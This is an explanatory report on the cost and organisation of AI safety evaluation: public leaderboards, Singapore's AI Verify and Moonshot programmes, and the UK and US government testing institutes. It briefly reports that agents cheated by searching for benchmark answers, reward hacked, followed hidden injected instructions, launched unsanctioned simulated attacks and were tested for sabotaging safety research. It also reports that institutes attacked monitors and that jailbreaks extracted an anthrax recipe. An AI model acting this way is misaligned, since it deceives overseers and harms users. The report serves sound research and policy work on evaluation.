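A public leaderboard ranks AI models by their scores on the same tests. One team runs every model and publishes the results, so only that team pays for the runs. AILuminate saves money in the same way, but a consortium has to agree on its rules, and some developers have kept their results out. A university, nonprofit or company with its own leaderboard can decide alone what to test and which models to name. Some also publish their transcripts, which other researchers can study for free.

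### Stanford's HELM

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in 2022. Until then developers had mostly chosen their own tests, so two models often had few scores in common. HELM runs many models on the same tasks, such as answering questions or summarising news, and scores them on accuracy, bias, toxicity, and how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, among other metrics. Readers can see the prompts and answers behind a score on the website.

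In 2024 the Stanford team added HELM Safety, which combines five existing tests, so the team only had to pay to run them. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and a set of prompts from Anthropic test whether a model complies with harmful requests. XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, which AILuminate doesn't measure. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the open-ended answers.

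AIR-Bench 2024, which HELM also hosts, draws 314 categories of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and tests them with 5,694 prompts. GPT-4o grades the answers with separate instructions for each category. A regulator can therefore look up results for a particular risk, but the average category has only 18 prompts. If a model refuses half of them, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so a category score can reveal a large weakness but can't distinguish between two similar models. The prompts are also public, so developers can train on them.

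### What an agent leaderboard costs

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) extends this approach to agents. It compares both models and scaffolds, the software around a model that controls its tools, memory and retries. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more. HAL's open-source software cut both to hours, partly by spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines.

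The HAL team ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Earlier results for these models were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had ever tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold. Surprisingly, giving a model more reasoning effort lowered its accuracy in most of the runs that tested this. On one science benchmark, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%.

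HAL mainly measures ability and does not cover hacking, but its transcripts contain evidence about safety that the scores don't. Some agents searched Hugging Face for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task, and others used the wrong credit card to book flights. Kapoor and colleagues found this behaviour by having a model search the transcripts of four benchmarks. They published the transcripts of every run, 2.5 billion tokens in total, so anyone studying how agents misbehave can use $40,000 worth of runs for free.

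Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used HAL's records to work out what it costs to test one agent once. The median bill came to roughly $800 in fees to model providers. The text says this covers eight benchmarks, but the cost table lists these seven:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Fixes software bugs | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
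| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions by searching the web | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| Total | | 982 | $790 | $7,630 |

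Costs vary by model far more than these medians suggest. A single SWE-bench task cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. Costs for newer models can be just as hard to predict. *EarlyEval* lists the cost of one pass through five agent benchmarks in June 2026, and its figures total $5,699 for a Claude 5 model, $3,095 for GPT-5.5 and $2,747 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was the cheapest of the three on one coding benchmark, at $64, and the most expensive on another, at $935, so an evaluator can't budget for a leaderboard from the price per token alone.

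### Why cheaper tokens haven't made testing cheap

The price of a token has fallen quickly, so these bills should in theory be shrinking. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tested this with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for three benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and coding. They estimated

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × t

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, performance is the model's score (converted to log-odds) and t is time. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls for a given score. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, it fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold on the mathematics. The estimate for coding was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, too few to rule out no fall at all.

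Leaderboards don't get the full benefit of falling prices because they need to test the newest models, which use far more tokens. The cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If testing today's best model costs $800, then at the slowest of these rates testing next year's best would cost $2,400, while testing a model that only matched today's best might cost $160. Safety evaluators mostly have to pay the higher price, since new dangers are most likely to appear in the most capable models.

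Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of benchmarking had stayed constant or increased across all models, not just those that set records. The average cost for SWE-bench Verified was roughly flat, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. These figures probably understate the problem for safety testing, because the study left out the newest agent benchmarks and those with very long inputs.

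### Testing on fewer tasks

Leaderboards can cut costs by running only some of the tasks. This has worked for chatbots, and Ndzomga cites research showing that a small, well-chosen set of questions can predict a model's score on HELM. It is harder for agents because changing the scaffold can alter which tasks an agent passes, and many agent benchmarks already have fewer than 100 tasks.

Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. If a share p of agents pass a task, the information it gives about a new agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for a task that half of agents pass and about 0.05 for one that 95% pass, so the second is nearly useless for telling agents apart. The method cut the number of tasks by 44–70%. If every task cost the same, the $790 bill would fall to between about $240 and $440.

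The shorter tests ranked agents well but were worse at predicting their scores. Across the checks, the best selection methods gave a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 between the predicted ranking and the true one. Even when new agents used a scaffold missing from the earlier data, the shorter tests put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But R², which would be 1 if the predicted scores were perfect, fell from 0.90 in the easiest check to 0.65 with an unfamiliar scaffold. The method also needs enough tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode had only four, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results.

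A ranking is enough for a company choosing between two agents, but deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires knowing what it can do, not whether it beats its rivals. The filter also removes the tasks that matter most for this decision. If a new model solved three of ten hacking tasks that no earlier model had solved, that would be a serious warning, but the shortened test wouldn't include any of the ten. Ndzomga recommends going back to the full benchmark when capabilities jump, though an evaluator may need the full benchmark to notice the jump.

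*EarlyEval* keeps all the tasks but stops a run once its result looks certain. Separate classifiers detect signs of success and signs of failure, such as an agent repeating the same edit after the same error. The method saved 13–26% of steps on three benchmarks and changed each agent's score by only one or two points on average. In one 45-step run, the agent had fixed the bug by step 23 and spent the remaining steps checking its work, so stopping there would have halved the cost.

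Early stopping is riskier in a safety test than in a test that measures only whether an agent can do something. An agent that has finished its task might go on to delete files or contact an outside server, and a run stopped at step 23 would not record it.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It measures how well a developer's safeguards stop people from using a model for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, among other threats. Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, so their results don't show how the safeguards compare with a competitor's. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts.

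The score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every domain and $24 in the cyber domain alone. Finding them for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would need more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

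FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try another, so the public is only as safe as the available capable model with the weakest safeguards. This is a strong reason for one team to test every developer's models. FAR.AI also suggests that governments use the leaderboard results to decide which models to test with their limited budgets, which could save more than the leaderboard costs.

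The dollar figures assume a low-effort attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, so readers can't tell from it which of the two strongest models is safer. FAR.AI held back some attacks and says that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. Its launch announcement doesn't name a funder for the leaderboard or set out any rules on conflicts of interest, which is a notable gap for an organisation that publicly ranks companies.

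### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, launched a broader leaderboard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It covers misuse for chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, bias, and agents that cheat or act against their users. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks and keeps the items private. It also runs public competitions, with more than $1 million in prizes so far, in which people try to break anonymous models, and it uses the successful attacks in its tests.

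Results vary widely between models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to the news site iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report. Another hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Within 15 attacks, these instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

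Rates on different benchmarks aren't comparable. The main figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that safeguards fail within one attempt, which was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra on biology. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but iAfrica reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Coverage also varies by benchmark. In early December the misuse tests covered 54 models and the reward-hacking test only 20, so a model's absence from a ranking isn't evidence that it is safe or unsafe.

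Gray Swan has more obvious conflicts of interest than a university. It raised $40 million from investors in May 2026, and its announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. It also developed 12 of its new safety benchmarks with NVIDIA. Gray Swan has an independence policy and says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. NVIDIA came last on hidden instructions, which is some evidence that partners don't get special treatment.

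OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking, and outsiders can't check those results against the private test items. The tracker's list of changes includes a result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Cygnet is Gray Swan's own product, the company is scoring its own product on a test it wrote.

Outside evaluators have no uniform rules for handling such conflicts, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A leaderboard that tests only publicly available models doesn't have to stay on good terms with developers to get early access, but it can't find a danger before the public can use the model.

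### Reusing results, and why evaluators still rerun tests

Published results can save later researchers money. Repeating the 242 HAL runs in Ndzomga's data would have cost about $46,000. *EarlyEval* trained its classifiers on more than 21,000 recorded runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of testing dozens of models by multiplying token counts from Epoch AI, a research institute, by old prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. They recovered the prices from archived web pages and had to discard results where Epoch hadn't recorded which version of a model it tested.

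A shared database therefore has to hold more than scores. The EvalEval Coalition asks for transcripts and settings, and Gundlach and colleagues add the price and the computing resources used. Gundlach and colleagues also criticise private testing companies for keeping benchmark costs and past prices hidden or hard to find. These companies may have a commercial reason to do so, because selling data is one way to pay for the runs.

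Even with a complete record, an evaluator may have good reason to rerun a test, partly because its own agent probably uses a different scaffold, prompt or spending limit, and a result for one combination may not hold for another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that testing whole systems or groups of agents adds more sources of variation.

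The model may also have changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name and address. Services that resell access to many models, such as OpenRouter, could by default supply versions compressed to different degrees under one name. A score from March may therefore be for a model that is no longer available in June, and only a new run would reveal the change.

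Mistakes are another reason to share transcripts as well as scores. After paying for a large set of runs on the airline benchmark, the HAL team searched its transcripts and discovered that one scaffold had leaked data that invalidated the results, so it removed them. A group that reused only the scores would probably have reused the mistake too.

An evaluator who doubts HAL's results could rerun a random tenth of the attempts for about $4,000 and use the published transcripts to help explain any differences. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so an evaluator who doubts one of its scores can't do this and has to trust the company or pay for a different test.

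## Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Project Moonshot

Most companies that use AI run products built on top of a model. A bank with a customer service chatbot adds its own instructions, documents and software, any of which can go wrong. Public leaderboards rank the underlying models and don't cover the finished product. Singapore has concentrated on testing products like these. It has no developer of leading models, so its government shares costs mainly by bringing companies together. The government gives away software and guidance, and introduces companies that need testing to firms that sell it.

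### A foundation owned by a regulator

Singapore does most of this work through the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit it launched in June 2023. According to *About the Foundation*, it is a wholly owned subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media. It is named after AI Verify, a toolkit that IMDA developed in consultation with companies such as Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank and released for trial in 2022. The toolkit checks older kinds of AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, for fairness, explainability and robustness.

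PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists seven initial premier members: IMDA, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. More than 60 general members also joined, including Meta, Adobe and Singapore Airlines. There are now nine premier members, as Aicadium is no longer one and Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro, a firm that sells AI testing, have joined.

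Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one person to a governing committee and gets one vote. The committee guides the foundation's strategy and its plans for the software. General members have no vote. Premier members such as Google and Microsoft can therefore influence what the free tools do, but they lack the legal rights that members of a company normally have, and IMDA still owns the organisation.

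The charter sets no membership fees and leaves each member's obligations to a separate agreement, so it is hard to tell how companies and taxpayers share the cost. The software has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use it without joining. Members probably get influence and publicity more than access. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, for example, the company ABV says that joining reinforces its role as a safety layer for businesses that use AI.

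### Testing a chatbot with Moonshot

Project Moonshot is the foundation's free toolkit for testing language models and the applications built on them. It came out as a beta in May 2024. The organisations that helped design it include the hospital group Thomson Medical, the telecoms company Singtel, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and MLCommons.

A telecoms company that wants to test a support chatbot with Moonshot first needs a connector, which is code that sends prompts to the chatbot and collects its replies. Moonshot includes connectors for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and these need only an access key. But to test the chatbot with its instructions and documents in place, the company has to write its own connector. The AI Verify Foundation designed connectors to take as few lines of code as possible.

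The company then picks its questions. Moonshot includes tests from Stanford's HELM and from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks that Google organised, and the company can add its own. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of a local test, in which a model judges whether nasi lemak is an Indian rice dish served with braised chicken. The statement is false because nasi lemak is a Malay dish. The telecoms company would write similar questions about its prices and contracts.

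The next step is red teaming, in which people or software try to make the chatbot misbehave, for example by revealing another customer's details. The foundation also recommends reading the failures and putting confidence intervals on the scores. If the company accepts an error rate of at most 5% and finds six wrong answers in 200, the measured rate is 3%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%, so the true rate may be above the limit. With 24 wrong answers in 800, the same 3% rate has an interval of about 2–4%, and the chatbot passes.

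The company needs to test the chatbot repeatedly because it will keep changing the chatbot's instructions and documents. A newer version of Moonshot therefore runs inside the automatic checks that software teams apply to each change. IMDA released a separate web application alongside it, which helps a company use 11 governance principles to assess how responsibly it manages its AI.

Inspect could run most of these tests too, but its main users are researchers who want to know what a model could do if misused. Moonshot is also for compliance teams and AI product owners, who want to know whether a product gives false answers or leaks data. Its core tests cover five risks: false or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and weakness to adversarial prompts. They do not cover whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen.

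There is little public evidence that many companies use Moonshot. In February 2026 Ecosyste.ms recorded 308 stars (users' bookmarks) and 59 copies of the code on GitHub. The repository had only two open issues, which could mean that the maintainers fix problems quickly or that few people report any. In May, Depscope's *aiverify-moonshot*, a page from a service that rates software packages, listed the package as still at version 0.7.6, with 26 downloads a week. That is very few for a tool that any company with a chatbot could use, though the count excludes companies that install Moonshot another way, and the newer version may have drawn some users away.

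### Pairing companies with testing firms

The foundation has had more visible success matching organisations with AI testers. In February 2025 it and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains the rules. Each application had to use at least one large language model and be in use or intended for use, not a demonstration. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model or the company's paperwork. The foundation argued that most existing work dealt with model safety, whereas a product's safety also depends on its setting and the other systems attached to it. For example, a false answer could be dangerous in a hospital but only a nuisance on a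 staff helpdesk.

Choosing the tests turned out to be harder than running them. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," said Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, in a comment published by the AI Verify Foundation. Matthew Dodgson of PwC said that a company replacing an internal process needs outputs that are accurate and also meet its own, often subjective, standards. According to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, published by Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, the pilot also showed that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This limits how much money free software like Moonshot can save, since it can't replace those experts.

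The pilot's financial cost is unclear. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025) reports that more than 100 participants contributed "hundreds of hours". That would be fewer than ten hours each, which seems low for designing tests, running them and writing up the results, so the true total may well be higher.

In July 2025 the foundation turned the pilot into a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A company applies, the foundation introduces it to suitable testers, and the company negotiates with one of them. The pair has three months to finish the tests and write a case study. The tests run on the systems of the company or its tester because, despite its name, the programme provides no isolated computing environment.

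Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation charges nothing for its introductions or advice, but the testing firm may charge, particularly if it has already done one test for free. In 2025 the foundation was "working towards" paying part of the company's bill, with preference for tests done in Singapore, and its later FAQ uses the same words. A tester from PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing and wanted smaller businesses to have access to it.

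By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The newest group had 13 applications, so the total appears to include the 17 from the pilot. So the programme has continued but hasn't grown quickly.

Two of the 13 show why a company can't rely on a general benchmark. Changi General Hospital had Guardrails AI test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. AILuminate doesn't measure the accuracy of such advice. Kasikorn Business Technology Group, a Thai company, had the firm Vulcan test an internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A general English test would miss faults that appear only when staff switch languages mid-sentence.

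Other companies can learn from the published case studies, which describe the risks, methods, thresholds and difficulties, and the effort required. The test results stay private between the company and its tester, so another hospital could copy the approach but couldn't tell how well Changi's chatbot performed. Confidentiality is probably necessary to get companies to take part, since few would volunteer a product for a test that might embarrass them in public.

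It also means the programme can't help buyers compare products. In May 2026 Resaro and the nonprofit Partnership on AI published a report arguing that the AI market still has no independent measure of quality like a car's crash-test rating, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. Resaro sells tests, so it has an interest in the argument, but nothing in the sandbox contradicts it.

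### The Starter Kit and the accreditation of testers

IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write its Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models. It explains how a company can choose the relevant risks, test for each one and decide whether the results meet a threshold. The 2025 draft covered four risks. The final version, published in January 2026, adds biased decisions, so it covers the five risks that Moonshot tests.

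Companies in the sandbox don't have to follow the kit or use Moonshot, but the foundation asks them to say which parts they found irrelevant and why they chose other tools. This is an easy way to improve the shared guidance, because companies that reject it have usually thought about what was missing.

The kit is also used as a standard for judging testing firms. In May 2026 the government announced a scheme to accredit them, because businesses had no clear way to tell which were competent. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, says many testers may simply run open-source benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system, which he calls a useful starting point but "not enough". The main danger of free test sets is that a firm can download them, charge for running them and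 produce an impressive report that misses the client's real risks.

The foundation has since launched the scheme and accredited a first batch of firms. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It shows that a firm can do certain kinds of test, but doesn't certify the products the firm examines. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also requires a commitment to do business in Singapore. That makes sense for a government trying to build a local industry, but it makes the scheme less useful as a model for other countries.

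### Influence abroad and dependence on IMDA

Singapore's influence on standards may matter more than its software. It has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* traces the proposal to AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox. If other countries adopt the standard, companies that don't use Moonshot could still end up following methods that Singapore worked out with a few dozen firms. IMDA has also worked with NIST on documents that map AI Verify's requirements onto NIST's framework for managing AI risk, so that companies operating in both Singapore and the United States can avoid some duplicated compliance work.

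Partnering with MLCommons also helps a small country get more than it could build alone. MLCommons contributed to Moonshot, and the foundation has worked with it and the National University of Singapore on the Chinese version of AILuminate. MLCommons gains people who know Chinese, and Singapore gets a test in one of its official languages without developing its own grading system. Singapore has also tested models jointly with Japan and other countries.

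Frontier developers have less reason to use any of this. Google and Microsoft sit on the governing committee, but OpenAI and Anthropic aren't premier members, and the sandbox excludes tests of the underlying models by design. A developer worried about whether its next model can attack a power grid would get little from the Starter Kit. This limits what the Singapore approach can do for AI safety, but the approach can still help the thousands of companies that deploy chatbots, a much larger group than the handful that train leading models.

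Dependence on IMDA is a more serious weakness. IMDA owns the foundation, votes on its committee, writes the Starter Kit and helps to run the sandbox. Having one agency in charge has sped up the work. IMDA and the foundation went from a pilot to a published guide and an accreditation scheme in about 15 months, while MLCommons, which works by consensus, was missing its deadlines. But if IMDA's priorities changed, only the code and documents would be sure to survive. The introductions would stop, and the accreditations would lapse within a year.

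The foundation also has a conflict of interest to manage. Resaro has a vote on the governing committee, tests products in the sandbox and expressed interest in accreditation before the scheme launched. The charter doesn't give the committee power over individual accreditation decisions, so Resaro may have no influence over its own accreditation. But the committee guides the strategy of the body that will judge Resaro's competitors, and the foundation should publish rules that keep the two roles apart.

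## Government testing institutes and what they publish

Singapore's programmes help companies test products built on someone else's model. Other governments test the underlying models, sometimes before public release. UK AISI is one of the largest and best-funded of these testing bodies. Its US counterpart is a small centre at NIST. In 2026 the government renamed the centre from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Taxpayers fund both bodies, so their findings could spare other organisations the cost of running the same tests, but only if those organisations can see them.

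### What a government can supply

Anyone can download the free tool Inspect and run a hacking test on a public model, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. UK AISI has access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of the UK science and technology department, which housed the institute at the time (DSIT, 2026).

Governments also have knowledge they can't share. UK AISI's staff include former intelligence officers, weapons inspectors and code breakers, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in 2026. Its director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A university may employ equally good chemists, but it has no routine way to check its test questions against what the security services know about real weapons programmes.

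Testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off also requires secure computers, to keep outsiders from stealing the model and to keep the model from reaching real systems. Public money helps pay for these computers but doesn't guarantee containment, as UK AISI's incidents in 2026 showed.

Governments can also keep tests secret, which keeps the questions out of training data. Secrecy matters even more when the material is itself dangerous. In a session that The New York Times watched, four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Publishing those prompts would give the same recipe to anyone who copied them.

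### From access agreement to published result

Government testing can begin with a voluntary agreement, as did UK AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit each company to work with the institute (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). UK AISI has no regulatory power, so a company that refused to cooperate would break its commitment but not the law.

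Anthropic announced Mythos in April but didn't release it to the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. In May, a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with Anthropic about Mythos before deployment, according to Westminster Brief.

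UK AISI tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges and on simulations of longer attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a skilled human about 20 hours. A capture-the-flag challenge may test only one skill, but a long attack fails if the model gets stuck at any stage. If a model succeeded at each of the 32 steps 90% of the time and couldn't retry, it would finish the attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it would finish in 19%, and at 98% in 52%. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does, while barely changing its scores on short challenges.

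The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos showed continued improvement on the short challenges and significant improvement on the simulations. A few weeks later, the institute described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its simulations from start to finish, so Mythos was presumably the first.

The institute then gives the developer feedback, which matters most in tests of safeguards. UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. In 2025 the institute's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. The public learns that these weaknesses existed, but the details go to the developer so it can fix them.

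UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Even a light evaluation usually takes the institute longer than that, so it almost certainly started this one before the announcement. The findings gave outsiders a government assessment of a model that almost none of them could have tested at any price.

The institute's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. They can measure how well a model hacks, but they can't inspect its training data for material close to their own tasks. Their main protection against such overlap is keeping the tasks secret.

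### UK AISI's budget and staff

Press reports give several figures for UK AISI's budget, partly because some cover one year and others cover several. The official plan in DSIT (2025) allocates £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The often-quoted £240 million is the total for those four years, to March 2030. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations" and warned that its figures were a guide that could change. Inflation would gradually reduce what the flat £60 million a year buys.

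In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the years the money covers. If the institute received it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. Months earlier, The New York Times had described the institute as backed by £360 million. That figure can't include the new £120 million, and it probably includes money from the institute's first years.

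UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies. Paying 100 people the maximum would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The rest of the budget has to cover costs such as other staff, computing, outside contractors and grants. The institute may find it easier to get money for computing than to hire people, because it can't come close to matching AI companies' salaries.

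Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Some private evaluators keep less separation from the companies they assess. The government has been less careful elsewhere in the same package. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab is separate from UK AISI, but the credits would become a conflict of interest if the lab's scientists were asked to judge those companies' models.

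In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Being closer to the Prime Minister may help the institute get attention and money, but it also makes its independence more important.

### What UK AISI publishes

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results and is its first public assessment of how the leading systems were changing. Models completed 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% by the time of the report. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

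According to the report, UK AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, Computer Weekly reported. Several hours is still not long for a determined attacker, but a developer can use the trend to argue that work on safeguards is working.

These figures go out of date quickly. The Trends Report, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 the institute wrote that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

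In 2026 the institute moved towards publishing separate evaluations of individual models, focusing mostly on hacking. The table lists the main evaluations.

| Subject | Month in 2026 | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | Second model to complete a simulated attack from start to finish |
| Open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July | About as good at hacking as closed models released 4–7 months earlier |
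| Kimi K3, a Chinese model, tested with the US centre | July | Behind the leading closed US models on hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | More unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers, in simulations, than earlier OpenAI models |

The July study of open-weight models is probably the most useful to governments. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer add or enforce safeguards, so the lag between closed and open models roughly shows how long a dangerous ability stays under a company's control. The lag was 6–10 months through most of 2025, and the time to prepare is shrinking. A university could run the same comparison because all these models are publicly available, but it would need to build a comparable set of hacking tasks and pay for every run.

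UK AISI also publishes findings that should make readers more careful with its scores. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It has tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it has attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their agents. It has studied filters that remove dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The filters worked, but further training on the removed material might undo their effect.

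However, the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It publishes a model's overall performance, tells developers about the specific weaknesses in their own products, and prepares national security agencies for future AI abilities through briefings and exercises. Developers can't learn from a competitor's private results, even though the same jailbreak may well work on their own models.

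### CAISSI and the end of its public reports

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and relied on voluntary agreements for developers to share details of their models. In late 2024, the US institute and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results.

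In April 2026 the centre got a new director, whom the government fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director alongside his main job. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 came out in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

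In November the Associated Press reported that the government had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. The AP relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. The evidence for this arrangement is therefore weaker than the evidence for the halt in publication, which anyone can observe.

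Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that officials might soften or hide findings to please technology companies. The counterargument is that a centre close to the president would be more prominent and might get more money. It needs more, since $10 million wouldn't pay for many thorough tests of frontier models after salaries. But nobody has announced an increase, and extra funding wouldn't reduce outsiders' costs if the centre still published nothing.

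The informality is a problem in itself because, if a CAISI report never appears, Congress can't easily find out whether the acting director, the Commerce Department or the White House stopped it. The UK also moved its institute towards the centre of government, but it announced the change publicly, so Parliament knows which minister to question.

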